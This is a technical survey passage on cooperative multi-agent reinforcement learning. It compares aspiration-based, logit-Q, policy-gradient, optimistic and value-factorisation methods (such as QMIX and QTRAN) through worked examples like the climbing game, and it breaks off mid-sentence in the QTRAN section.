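Yongacoglu and colleagues tested their algorithms on a game with two agents, two actions and two states. State 1 is good and state 2 is poor. If both agents choose the action with the same number as the current state, they have a 95 per cent chance of being in state 1 next. Otherwise, they have a 95 per cent chance of being in state 2. In state 2, they can either take a reward of −10 and probably stay there, or take −13 and probably move to state 1.

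At the discount factor of 0.8, only one of the 16 deterministic joint policies is optimal, and three others are suboptimal equilibria. The table shows the percentage of time that the agents' baseline policies were optimal, for four low experimentation rates:

| Version | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive aspirations, best replies | 64 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| Adaptive aspirations, random changes only | 43 | 78 | 86 | 95 |
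| Fixed aspirations, best replies | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 |
| Fixed aspirations, random changes only | 24 | 56 | 72 | 91 |

The two versions with fixed aspirations used the same phase length and the same high rates, so comparing them shows how much best replies help. At a low rate of 0.01, best replies raised the share of time spent at the optimum from 56 to 91 per cent. The versions with adaptive aspirations are harder to compare because their high rates, phase lengths and memories all differed.

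The bound for idealised agents is close to the simulation results for adaptive aspirations when dissatisfied agents always picked a random policy. It gives 38, 76, 86 and 97 per cent, compared with 43, 78, 86 and 95 in the simulation. The last result falls below the bound, probably because the simulated agents work with noisy scores and limited memories. With best replies, the bound is far too low. For the adaptive version at a low rate of 0.001, it gives 24 per cent, while the agents achieved 97.

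These runs used memories of 30 or 50 phases, so the method can work with much less memory than the proof requires, at least in a very small game. The runs do not test whether agents with fixed aspirations settle permanently, because the third theorem requires experimentation to fade and the simulation kept it constant. The percentages also exclude the reward that agents lose by trying random actions within a phase.

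### Logit-Q dynamics

Agents that follow logit-Q dynamics are less independent. Each agent sees its partners' actions and stores a value for every joint action, which makes it a joint-action learner in Claus and Boutilier's sense. The agents are still independent in a looser sense, because each chooses only its own action, in response to the others' last actions, and never searches for the best joint action.

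The method extends log-linear learning to games with several states. In a matrix game with a shared reward, log-linear learning favours the best joint action. In each state, the agents treat their current joint-action values as the payoffs of a matrix game. When they visit the state, one randomly chosen agent revises its action, and the others repeat the actions they last took there.

The difficulty is that the payoffs change as the agents learn about later states. Unlu and Sayin (2022), in *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, have the agents keep their values fixed during episodes that grow longer over time. After episode $t$, the agents estimate the value $v_t(s)$ of each state and update

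$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_t(s').$$

If the agents set $v_t(s)$ to the average value of the joint actions they played in state $s$, their estimates eventually come within $T\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ of the true optimal values, where $T$ is the temperature and $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. In the climbing game, with $T=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this error could be as large as 22, compared with an optimal value of 110. If the agents instead use the value of the joint action they played most often, exploration doesn't distort their estimates, which converge to the true optimal values. Both results hold with probability 1.

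The theorem assumes that the agents know the rewards and transition probabilities, and that any state can be reached from any other in one step. Unlu and Sayin say the second condition can be relaxed. They also prove a version in which each agent decides separately whether to revise its action, which adds an error that disappears as revisions become rarer.

Even with exact values, the agents sometimes play suboptimally because they keep exploring at a constant temperature. At $T=1$, they would play the best joint action in the climbing game about 97 per cent of the time in the long run. Lowering the temperature brings this closer to 100 per cent but greatly slows the search. Agents that know the payoffs and both start by playing action 2 would need about 3,300 rounds on average to reach the optimum at $T=1$, and nearly 3 million at $T=0.5$. They usually get there through joint actions worth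 5 or 6 and then 0, which avoids the penalty of −30.

*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) removes the need for episodes and for knowledge of the game. The agents update their joint-action values at every step, using a form of Q-learning with shrinking step sizes. Donmez and colleagues object that both Yongacoglu and colleagues' phases and the earlier episodes require agents to coordinate on when to stop updating.

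The proof divides time into growing intervals, which are used only for the analysis. Within each interval, it compares the real agents with imaginary ones whose values stay fixed. Because the step sizes shrink, the two behave more and more alike. With probability 1, the value estimates and the agents' record of their joint play both come within an error of the optimum that the theorem specifies. Like the theorem for optimal adaptive learning, this guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how long learning takes.

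### One bit per agent

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) returns to agents that see only the state and their own rewards, but lets each agent broadcast one bit after each phase. The method applies to games where agents' rewards differ, and the designer chooses the measure of social welfare.

In the first version, each agent picks a random deterministic policy for each phase and estimates its value. It then signals "content" or "discontent". An agent whose policy falls too far short of a best reply always signals discontent. Otherwise it signals content with a probability that rises steeply with its value. In a common-interest game where $n$ agents weight that value equally, the probability that they all signal content is

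$$\xi^{\,n(C-U)},$$

where $U$ is the value of the joint policy, $C$ is an upper bound on it, and $\xi$ is a shared number between 0 and 1. Each agent counts how often each of its own policies led to unanimous content, and eventually commits to the one with the highest count.

This rule avoids relative overgeneralisation because most of the count comes from the best outcomes. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $C=110$ and $\xi=0.95$ in the climbing game, and the agents skip the check for best replies. They always signal content when both play action 1, but only 1.7 per cent of the time when both play action 2. Agent 1's count for action 1 grows about 45 times as fast as its count for action 2, even though action 1 brings the lowest average reward against a random partner.

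The paper proves a limit on expected regret after $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le C_1 + C_2\log T + C_3\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate of random actions within a phase. The last term grows linearly with time because agents that evaluate policies while their partners explore may commit to a slightly inferior joint policy. In a common-interest game they could avoid this by skipping the best-reply check and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, since the best joint policy is already an equilibrium. A second version, in which agents keep alternating between exploring and exploiting, has the same form of guarantee but needs an extra bit before each phase.

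The growth is logarithmic, but its constants depend heavily on the number of joint policies. The tests used three agents, three actions and three states, which gives 19,683 joint policies. For a run of 200 million steps, the theorem requires more than 20 billion exploration phases. The tests used one million phases of 200 or 250 steps, and average welfare still came close to the optimum over 50 runs. All of these games had unequal rewards, so the experiments did not test the method on a common-interest game.

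The proof also assumes accurate value estimates and a single optimal joint policy, so it does not cover the penalty game. The agents would probably still coordinate there, because a phase in which both play action 1 and signal that they are content raises both agents' counts for action 1. Coordination can fail when optimal joint actions overlap. If the optimal joint actions are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3), agent 1 is likely to have its highest count for action 1 and agent 2 for action 3, and they would then commit to (1, 3), which is not optimal. The paper notes that agents could solve this by observing one another's actions. Agents with aspiration levels don't need to, because they stay at whichever optimum they reach.

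### Changing policies gradually

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, modify Arslan and Yüksel's method without any communication or aspiration levels. Each agent keeps one set of values for choosing actions and learns another during each phase. It then moves the first set part of the way towards the second:

$$Q_{\text{act}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{act}} + \alpha\,Q_{\text{learned}}.$$

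With probability $\lambda$ it skips this update. The agents explore at a constant rate $\varepsilon$ and use Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that accounts for their own future exploration.

Martucci and colleagues prove that agents in weakly acyclic games eventually play an equilibrium with any desired probability below 1, provided the phases are long enough. The proof works for any exploration rate $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, whereas Arslan and Yüksel need $\varepsilon$ to be small. But the guaranteed equilibrium is one for agents that explore at that rate, and it may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the climbing game at $\varepsilon=0.2$, both agents favouring action 3 is such an equilibrium, because occasional penalties make actions 1 and 2 less attractive, so the agents could settle on an outcome worth 5.

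Martucci and colleagues also study how the update speed $\alpha$ affects which equilibrium the agents reach, but they analyse and simulate only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agents' interests partly conflict. Slower updates make the agents more likely to reach the equilibrium whose actions have the larger value advantage over the alternatives. This sometimes favours cooperation and sometimes defection.

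The same reasoning suggests that gradual updates would help in the two-action common-interest game. If the agents start mismatched, the one playing 1 would gain 11 points by switching and the one playing 2 would gain only one, so the one playing 1 usually switches first and they reach the optimum. With very small updates, little exploration and random starting values, they would reach it from about 94 per cent of mismatched starts, compared with 50 per cent when agents switch immediately. But agents that both start with action 1 would stay there, so about 28 per cent of all runs would still end in the bad equilibrium.

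## Policy-gradient learners

Policy-gradient methods are designed to change behaviour gradually. Each agent stores the probability of every action in every state, rather than acting greedily on value estimates. After each batch of experience, it shifts these probabilities in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Many of the strongest deep-learning methods for teams work this way.

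Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the joint policy, averaged over starting states. All agents update at once:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \text{Proj}\big[\pi_i + \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_i} J(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and Proj moves the result to the nearest set of valid probabilities. For a table of action probabilities, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_i(a_i \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d_\pi(s)\, \bar Q_i(s,a_i),$$

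where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agents spend in state $s$, and $\bar Q_i$ is the value of the agent's action averaged over its partners' current policies. This average exposes policy-gradient learners to relative overgeneralisation, just as it does Q-learners.

### The first step in the climbing game

In a single play of the climbing game, the gradient for each action is its average reward. The probabilities must sum to one, so only differences matter. As long as no probability reaches zero, each one changes in proportion to the action's average reward minus the plain mean over all the agent's actions. Under a uniform policy, this difference equals the action's advantage, which is its average reward minus what the agent's current policy earns. Two agents with uniform policies earn −3.44 on average:

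| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, average reward | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 1, advantage | −2.89 | −2.22 | 5.11 |
| Agent 2, average reward | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 2, advantage | −2.89 | −4.22 | 7.11 |

Both agents therefore move towards the safe third action. With a step size of 0.02, agent 1's probabilities become 28, 29 and 44 per cent, and agent 2's become 28, 25 and 48 per cent.

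If both agents continue with exact gradients, they drop action 1 completely within six steps. Agent 2 then plays only action 3, so agent 1 gradually moves to action 2, and agent 2 eventually follows. After about 170 steps, they have settled on the equilibrium worth 7. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners followed the same path, but sampling noise and estimation errors can't explain the result here because the gradients are exact.

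### Markov potential games

The main convergence results cover a class of games called Markov potential games. In the definition of Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, there must be a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy such that, whenever one agent changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$,

$$V^i_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

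In other words, one function gives the change in any agent's value when only that agent changes its policy. Every common-interest game meets this definition. The agents have the same value function $V$, so setting $\Phi = V$ makes the two sides identical.

A stochastic game can lack a potential even if each state, taken alone, is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which one agent receives 2 in the first state and the other receives 2 in the second, whatever they do. Their actions together determine the next state, and each agent is better off in a different one, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium and no potential. This conflict cannot arise when the agents receive identical rewards.

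In a Markov potential game, the gradient of each agent's value with respect to its own policy parameters equals the gradient of the potential $\Phi$ with respect to those parameters. If each agent follows its own gradient, their combined update is therefore the same as that of a single optimiser doing gradient ascent on $\Phi$, and with small enough steps $\Phi$ never decreases.

### Convergence rates and what they guarantee

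With exact gradients and a suitable step size, Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone, within

$$T = \frac{16\,n\gamma D^2 |S| A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, and $D$ is the mismatch coefficient, which measures how unevenly different policies visit the states. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound about 100,000 times larger. If the agents estimate gradients from experience and keep exploring, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so a tenfold improvement in precision takes a million times as many steps.

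Step sizes larger than the theory prescribes can work in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that chose among four locations and had unequal rewards. The theoretical step size was roughly 0.00000001, but all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium at 0.0001. At 0.001, the runs no longer converged consistently.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves similar rates. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows as $|S|\sum_i |A_i|/\varepsilon^2$, which depends on the sum of the agents' action counts. The corresponding bound for a central controller depends on the product of those counts, but the controller reaches a global optimum, while the separate agents are guaranteed to reach only an equilibrium. The paper's sampling method also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples. As in Arslan and Yüksel's method, agents hold their policies fixed while they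 gather data and observe only the state, their own actions and their own rewards.

These results require every state to have a positive chance of being visited under every joint policy. Without this condition, learning can get stuck, as in Boutilier's game when every round begins in the start state. Suppose agent 1 always opts out and would play $b$ in the matching state, where agent 2 would play $a$. Agent 1 gains nothing by opting in slightly more often, because it would then mismatch, or by changing its action in a state it never enters. Gradient ascent therefore leaves its policy unchanged, although changing both parts would raise the reward from 6 to 10. If some rounds began in the matching state, the mismatch would lower the average reward, and gradient ascent would push each agent toward changing its action there.

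If an agent's partners keep their policies fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Under this condition, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal, so the agent cannot get stuck at a policy worse than its best reply. But this applies to one agent at a time, so the agents can still settle on a poor equilibrium. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that every strict equilibrium is a strict local maximum of the potential, so agents that start close enough to one converge to it, even if its return is low.

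The guaranteed neighbourhood around a strict equilibrium is larger when deviating from it loses more reward. In the climbing game, the smallest loss from deviating is 11 at the optimum and 1 at the equilibrium worth 7, so the optimum's guaranteed neighbourhood is 11 times wider. Uniform policies lie outside both neighbourhoods, and the first few steps from them lead away from the optimum. In the paper's own common-interest example, two agents each choose one of two networks and earn 2 or 1 for being in the same one. This game has 13 strict equilibria with different total rewards, and the agents' starting point determines which one they reach.

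More recent work lets agents learn from less information. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents that see only the state and their own realised costs. It bounds the average equilibrium gap, which is how much an agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. If agents freeze their policies while sampling, the part of the bound that depends on the length of learning, $T$, shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. If they update after every step and the game never resets, it shrinks roughly as $T^{-2/15}$. Halving this part of the bound therefore requires $T$ to be about 16 times as large in the first case and 180 times as large in the second. An earlier method for the second case had a guarantee only in the limit.

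Etesami's bounds also avoid the mismatch coefficient, which can be very large in games with many states. However, they include a fixed term for how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. This term remains even when agents have common interests, and it is large in games like Boutilier's, where agent 1 alone decides which state comes next. More fundamentally, a zero equilibrium gap does not guarantee the best payoff. In the climbing game, the gap is zero when both agents play action 2, which earns 7 instead of 11.

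### Updating one agent at a time

Large simultaneous updates can reduce the shared return even when each would help on its own. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that each choose a number and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1. The means start at −0.25 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2, so the expected reward is −0.06. Agent 1 can gain by raising its mean, and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by 1, the most the paper's limit on policy change allows, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, its mean is already positive when agent 2 updates, so agent 2 raises its own mean to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

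Kuba and colleagues build on this idea with a formula that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A^{j}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1},a_j).$$

Each term is the gain from agent $j$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of those after it. The agents update one at a time in a random order, and each takes the earlier agents' new policies into account as it maximises its own term minus a penalty for changing its policy too much. An agent that cannot improve its term can leave its policy unchanged, so the shared return never falls. Kuba and colleagues also prove that the joint policies can converge only to equilibria, provided that every order has some chance of being used and every policy gives each action at least a small fixed probability.

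This guarantee does not help the agents find the best equilibrium. From uniform policies in the climbing game, the joint action (1, 1) has an advantage of 14.44, which splits into −2.89 for agent 1 and 17.33 for agent 2. If agent 1 updates first, it uses only its own term of −2.89 for action 1, so it moves towards action 3, which has an advantage of 5.11. Once the agents reach the equilibrium worth 7, the requirement that each update improve the return keeps them there, because whichever agent moved first towards action 1 would lower the return.

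Two practical algorithms approximate the procedure in the proof. HATRPO limits the average change in each policy, while HAPPO uses a clipping rule that requires less computation. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) strengthens their theoretical basis by showing that the objectives they actually optimise fit a more general framework.

Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO with MAPPO, a widely used method in which all agents update at once and share a value estimate during training. Every method won all its matches on three maps of the combat game StarCraft II, so those results did not show which was better. In simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, HATRPO and HAPPO received higher rewards than MAPPO, and the gap widened with the number of agents.

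MAPPO also used the same policy for every agent in this comparison, which can hurt performance. Suppose $n$ agents earn a reward only if exactly the first half or exactly the second half plays action 1. Agents that share one policy, and cannot tell which agent they are, do best by choosing each action with probability 1/2, which succeeds with probability $2/2^n$, or 1 in 512 for ten agents.

### Ignoring negative advantages

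The remaining methods change the gradient itself. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, modify MAPPO by replacing every negative advantage with zero. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, each agent maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A^+,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^+\big), \qquad A^+ = \max(A,0).$$

Clipping $\rho$, which MAPPO already did, limits how far the policy moves in one update. With the change to $A$, a bad outcome no longer lowers an action's probability, which falls only when other actions become more likely.

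MAPPO estimates advantages from the rewards the agents receive, so each joint action in the climbing game counts separately. When agent 1 plays action 1 against a uniform partner, the advantages are 14.44, −26.56 and 3.44. Setting the negative advantage to zero gives an average of 5.96. The same calculation gives 6.63 for action 2 and 5.11 for action 3, so zeroing negative advantages moves action 3, the safe action, from first place to last. Agent 2's averages are 5.96, 4.63 and 7.11, so it still moves towards action 3 at first. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.02, both agents favour action 1 after about 15 steps and later reach the optimum.

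Zhao and colleagues' experiments gave the following average rewards per round:

| Game | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | Optimistic MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 7 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty, k = −25 to −100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

HATRPO's average of 6 matches neither deterministic equilibrium, so the practical algorithm can fail to achieve even what the theorem guarantees in the limit. Two general exploration methods did no better than MAPPO in these games.

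The optimistic method succeeds at $k=-100$ even though the clipped averages under uniform play still favour action 2, by 20.4 to 16.5. They favour it because the penalties lower the agents' average return so far that even a reward of 0 is well above it. The agents probably move away from action 2 because its advantage shrinks as they play it more often and their average return approaches 2, while an occasional match worth 10 still has a large advantage.

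Optimistic MAPPO beat strong competitors on 13 of 19 tasks and equalled them on the other six. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, HAPPO's agents left all deliveries to one cook, while the optimistic agents learned to circulate and deliver faster. On the robot tasks, the optimistic agents learned more slowly at first because they discard the information in negative advantages. A deep version of hysteretic Q-learning did poorly in Overcooked because its optimism inflated its value estimates. Optimistic MAPPO avoids this by estimating values in the ordinary way and being optimistic only when it updates the policy.

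Zhao and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the new update, so agents that reach one stay there. But suboptimal policies can also be fixed points. In the climbing game, agents that always play action 2 have an advantage of zero every round, so they keep playing it.

Like distributed Q-learning, the method can fail when rewards are random. Suppose the agents currently average 9 in the partly noisy climbing game. When both play action 2, they are equally likely to receive 14 or 0. The 14 has an advantage of 5, and the method counts the negative advantage of the 0 as zero, so the average is 2.5. When both play action 1, they always receive 11, an advantage of 2. The method therefore favors action 2, even though its average reward is only 7.

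Zhao and colleagues suggest multiplying negative advantages by a number between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. In this example, any number above one-ninth would restore the correct order. They tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on two tasks and found that optimism helped at each value. They left random rewards for later work.

### Assuming that partners will choose well

Pareto actor-critic, the method of Christianos and colleagues, is optimistic about partners but not about chance. During training, the agents learn a value $Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ for each joint action. Agent $i$ then follows the gradient it would face if its partners always made the best reply to its action:

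$$\nabla J_i \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\big(\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}) - V(s)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is the same as Claus and Boutilier's MaxQ, and in the climbing game it gives agent 1's actions values of 11, 7 and 5. From a uniform policy, the advantages are 3.33, −0.67 and −2.67, so the first step favours action 1. Agent 2's advantages are 3, −1 and −2. The partner's behaviour does not affect these numbers. The numbers are also the same in the partly noisy game, because the agents average the rewards of 14 and 0 for a joint action before taking the maximum.

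Christianos and colleagues report that the method found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-action games in which the agents agree on the best outcome, and in three larger matrix games. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of their harder tasks with many states.

As in other optimistic methods, however, taking the maximum doesn't break ties, such as the one between actions 1 and 3 in the penalty game. Agents that use the same learned values may still coordinate, because a small error in those values leads both to prefer the same action.

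Finding the maximum over joint actions also takes a lot of computation when there are many agents, so Christianos and colleagues developed a version that approximates the joint values with a graph of interactions between agents. This version had the second-highest returns in their tests, behind the full method. Both versions need centralised training, after which each agent acts on its own observations.

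### Optimism as risk-seeking

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put optimism on a more formal footing. They replace the average in the value function with one that gives more weight to good outcomes:

$$V^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\, e^{\beta Q^\pi(s,a)}.$$

The optimistic value is close to the ordinary average when $\beta$ is near 0 and approaches the best outcome the policy can produce as $\beta$ grows. It also equals the maximum, over all joint policies, of the ordinary value minus a penalty for how far the joint policy differs from the agents' own. No policy can therefore have an optimistic value above the true optimum. Since a deterministic policy's optimistic value equals its ordinary value, an optimal deterministic policy is still optimal under this objective.

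In the climbing game at $\beta=0.2$, applying the same formula to each action against a uniform partner gives values of 6.0, 4.5 and 2.3 for agent 1's actions, and 6.0, 2.6 and 4.3 for agent 2's. Both agents rank action 1 highest when $\beta$ is above about 0.125. Below that, at least one of them initially moves towards another action.

The exact objective applies this weighting only to the agents' choices of action and still averages over random transitions. The version that learns from samples also applies the weighting to chance outcomes, because each agent averages $e^{\beta r}$ over everything that follows its action. Zhang and colleagues derive this version only for deterministic transitions. In the partly noisy climbing game, it would assign the gamble between 14 and 0 a higher value than a certain 11 if $\beta$ exceeded about 0.21.

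Zhang and colleagues tested the method with exact values on a small grid, where the best position carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays. Ordinary learners mostly stayed at a safer but worse position, while optimistic learners spent most of their time at the best one. They then tested the sampled version on Matignon and colleagues' ball-balancing task, with ten runs per method. The best setting, $\beta=0.04$, scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary independent Q-learning. The 1.3-point lead over hysteretic Q-learning is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

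The theory does not guarantee that agents reach the best equilibrium either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of their objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The joint policy in which both agents play action 2 in the climbing game is therefore still a stationary point, and optimism helps only if it steers the agents away from that policy before they settle on it.

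## Centralised training with a factored value function

During centralised training, agents can pool everything they observe and learn values for joint actions. Afterwards, each must act alone, often with only a partial view of the state. Searching through the joint values is also slow when there are many agents. Centralised training alone therefore does not solve the coordination problem. In the climbing game, agents that shared a value estimate during training still settled on the safe action.

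Value factorisation builds the joint value $Q_{tot}$ out of individual values $Q_i$, one for each agent. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$. This works if the individually best actions form the jointly best action:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot}(s,a) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(s,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(s,a_n)\big).$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Two earlier methods satisfy it by restricting the form of $Q_{tot}$. VDN, short for value-decomposition network, uses a sum:

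$$Q_{tot}(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i).$$

QMIX allows any function of the individual values that never decreases when one of them rises:

$$Q_{tot}(s,a) = f_s\big(Q_1(s,a_1),\dots,Q_n(s,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

In QMIX, $f_s$ is a neural network with non-negative weights, which a second network computes from the state. Both methods train $Q_{tot}$ by Q-learning on the shared reward. Finding the best next joint action takes little computation, because ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 individual values in total.

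Under either restriction, the agents can still represent an optimal policy, since each agent only has to value its part of one optimal joint action above its other actions. But the agents learn these values by fitting $Q_{tot}$ to observed returns, and the closest fit may assign the highest value to a suboptimal joint action.

### The best additive fit

Son and colleagues show this with a game that later papers have used repeatedly:

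| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the training data contain every joint action equally often. The sum that minimises the squared error then estimates each cell as its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average. The first row and first column each average −5.33, the other rows and columns average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The optimal cell is estimated at $-5.33-5.33+4.44=-6.22$, the cells worth −12 at −4.89, and the cells worth 0 at −3.56. Because the cells worth 0 have the highest estimate, the agents choose one of them instead of the joint action worth 8.

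Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the general formula. If the agents chose their actions separately when they collected the data, the best additive fit is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[y(s,a)\big],$$

where $y$ is the Q-learning target for a joint action. Agents may also add constants that cancel in the sum. Only the first term depends on the agent's own action, and it is the same average over partners' choices that an independent Q-learner estimates. VDN therefore suffers from relative overgeneralisation just as independent learners do.

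This average depends on the data. Suppose each agent plays action 1 with probability $p$ and the other two actions equally often. Action 1 is then worth $8p-12(1-p)$ and each other action $-12p$, so action 1 has the higher value only if $p$ exceeds 37.5 per cent. Epsilon-greedy agents that favour action 1 play it more often than that unless they explore almost all the time, so they keep favouring it. Agents that favour action 2 or 3 play action 1 at most a third of the time, so they never switch to it.

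Wang and colleagues prove that VDN-style learning has at least one stable set of values that yields the optimal policy, provided the agents explore little and learn from their own recent behaviour. Bad stable points can also exist, and the 8/−12/0 game has both kinds. Uniform data can cause a worse problem when there are several states. They also prove that, in a two-state game with a discount factor above 0.8, additive values learned from such data grow without limit from any starting point.

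### Why a monotonic mixture can fail too

QMIX can represent more than a sum can, but it still requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partners do. In the 8/−12/0 game, action 1 is an agent's best choice if its partner plays 1 and its worst otherwise, so no monotonic mixture fits every cell. The table compares four fits under uniform data:

| Fit | Cell worth 8 | Cells worth −12 | Cells worth 0 | Total squared error |
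|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 |
| Monotonic | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
| Monotonic | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Monotonic | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

In this game, QMIX seems to fail because gradual training stops at a local optimum. The last fit is also monotonic, has the smallest error, and leads the agents to the optimum. But when Son and colleagues trained QMIX on uniform data, it learned about −8.08 for the whole first row and column, almost exactly the fit with an error of 320. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) concludes instead that QMIX's restricted form makes it choose the wrong joint action, but it presents the fit with an error of 400 as the best QMIX can do.

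Even exact fitting fails in a harder version of the game. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, raise the payoff to 6 when both agents play 2 or both play 3. The best monotonic fit that ranks the optimum first assigns −4.5 to every other cell, for an error of 486. A fit that assigns −8 to the first row and column, 6 to one of the cells worth 6, and 2 to the remaining three cells has an error of 344. Minimising the error therefore leaves the agents with 6 instead of 8.

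QMIX's fit also depends on the data. Rashid and colleagues point out that learning from stored experience weights each joint action by how often the agents played it. In the original game, the correct monotonic fit beats the one that gives −8 under uniform data only if each agent plays action 1 more than about 31.6 per cent of the time. Agents that favour another action and explore 10 per cent of the time play action 1 only 3.3 per cent of the time.

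### Weighted QMIX

Rashid and colleagues change how much each error counts. Their optimistic weighting is

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q_{tot}(s,a) < Q(s,a),\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Overestimating a bad joint action then costs little, while underestimating a good one costs the full amount. Their central weighting gives full weight only to the best joint action and $\alpha$ to all others. In the harder game with $\alpha=0.1$, central weighting reduces the error of the correct fit from 486 to 48.6. The best fit that puts the first row and column lowest has an error of about 117, so the correct fit now wins.

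The method resembles hysteretic Q-learning but compares estimates for complete joint actions, so it needs a second network that learns $Q$ without the monotonic restriction. It selects the next joint action that maximises $Q_{tot}$ and uses the unrestricted network to estimate that action's value.

For both weightings, Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that a small enough $\alpha$ makes $Q_{tot}$ rank the optimal joint action first. They also state that the unrestricted values converge to the true optimal values. The theorems assume exact fitting over every joint action in every state.

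*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in which the agents do not stay at the optimum, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A game with payoff rows (4, 3) and (−10, 3) shows how this can happen. If agent 2 is to prefer action 1, a monotonic mixture must give the −10 in the second row at least as high a value as the 3, and the error under central weighting is $84.5\alpha$. If agent 2 prefers action 2, the mixture only has to give the 4 and the 3 in the first row the same value, and the error is less than $\alpha$. The optimum then ties for the highest $Q_{tot}$, but agent 2 chooses action 2 based on its own values and the agents earn 3.

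### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value $Q$ alongside the individual values. Let $\hat a$ be the joint action that the agents individually prefer. When agents observe the full state, QTRAN requires

$$\sum_i Q_i(s,\hat a_i) = Q(s,\hat a), \qquad \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i) \ge Q(s,a)\ \text{ for all other } a.$$

The sum may overestimate bad joint actions by any amount, as long as it stays highest at $\hat a$. These conditions ensure that $\hat a$ is optimal, because for any other joint action

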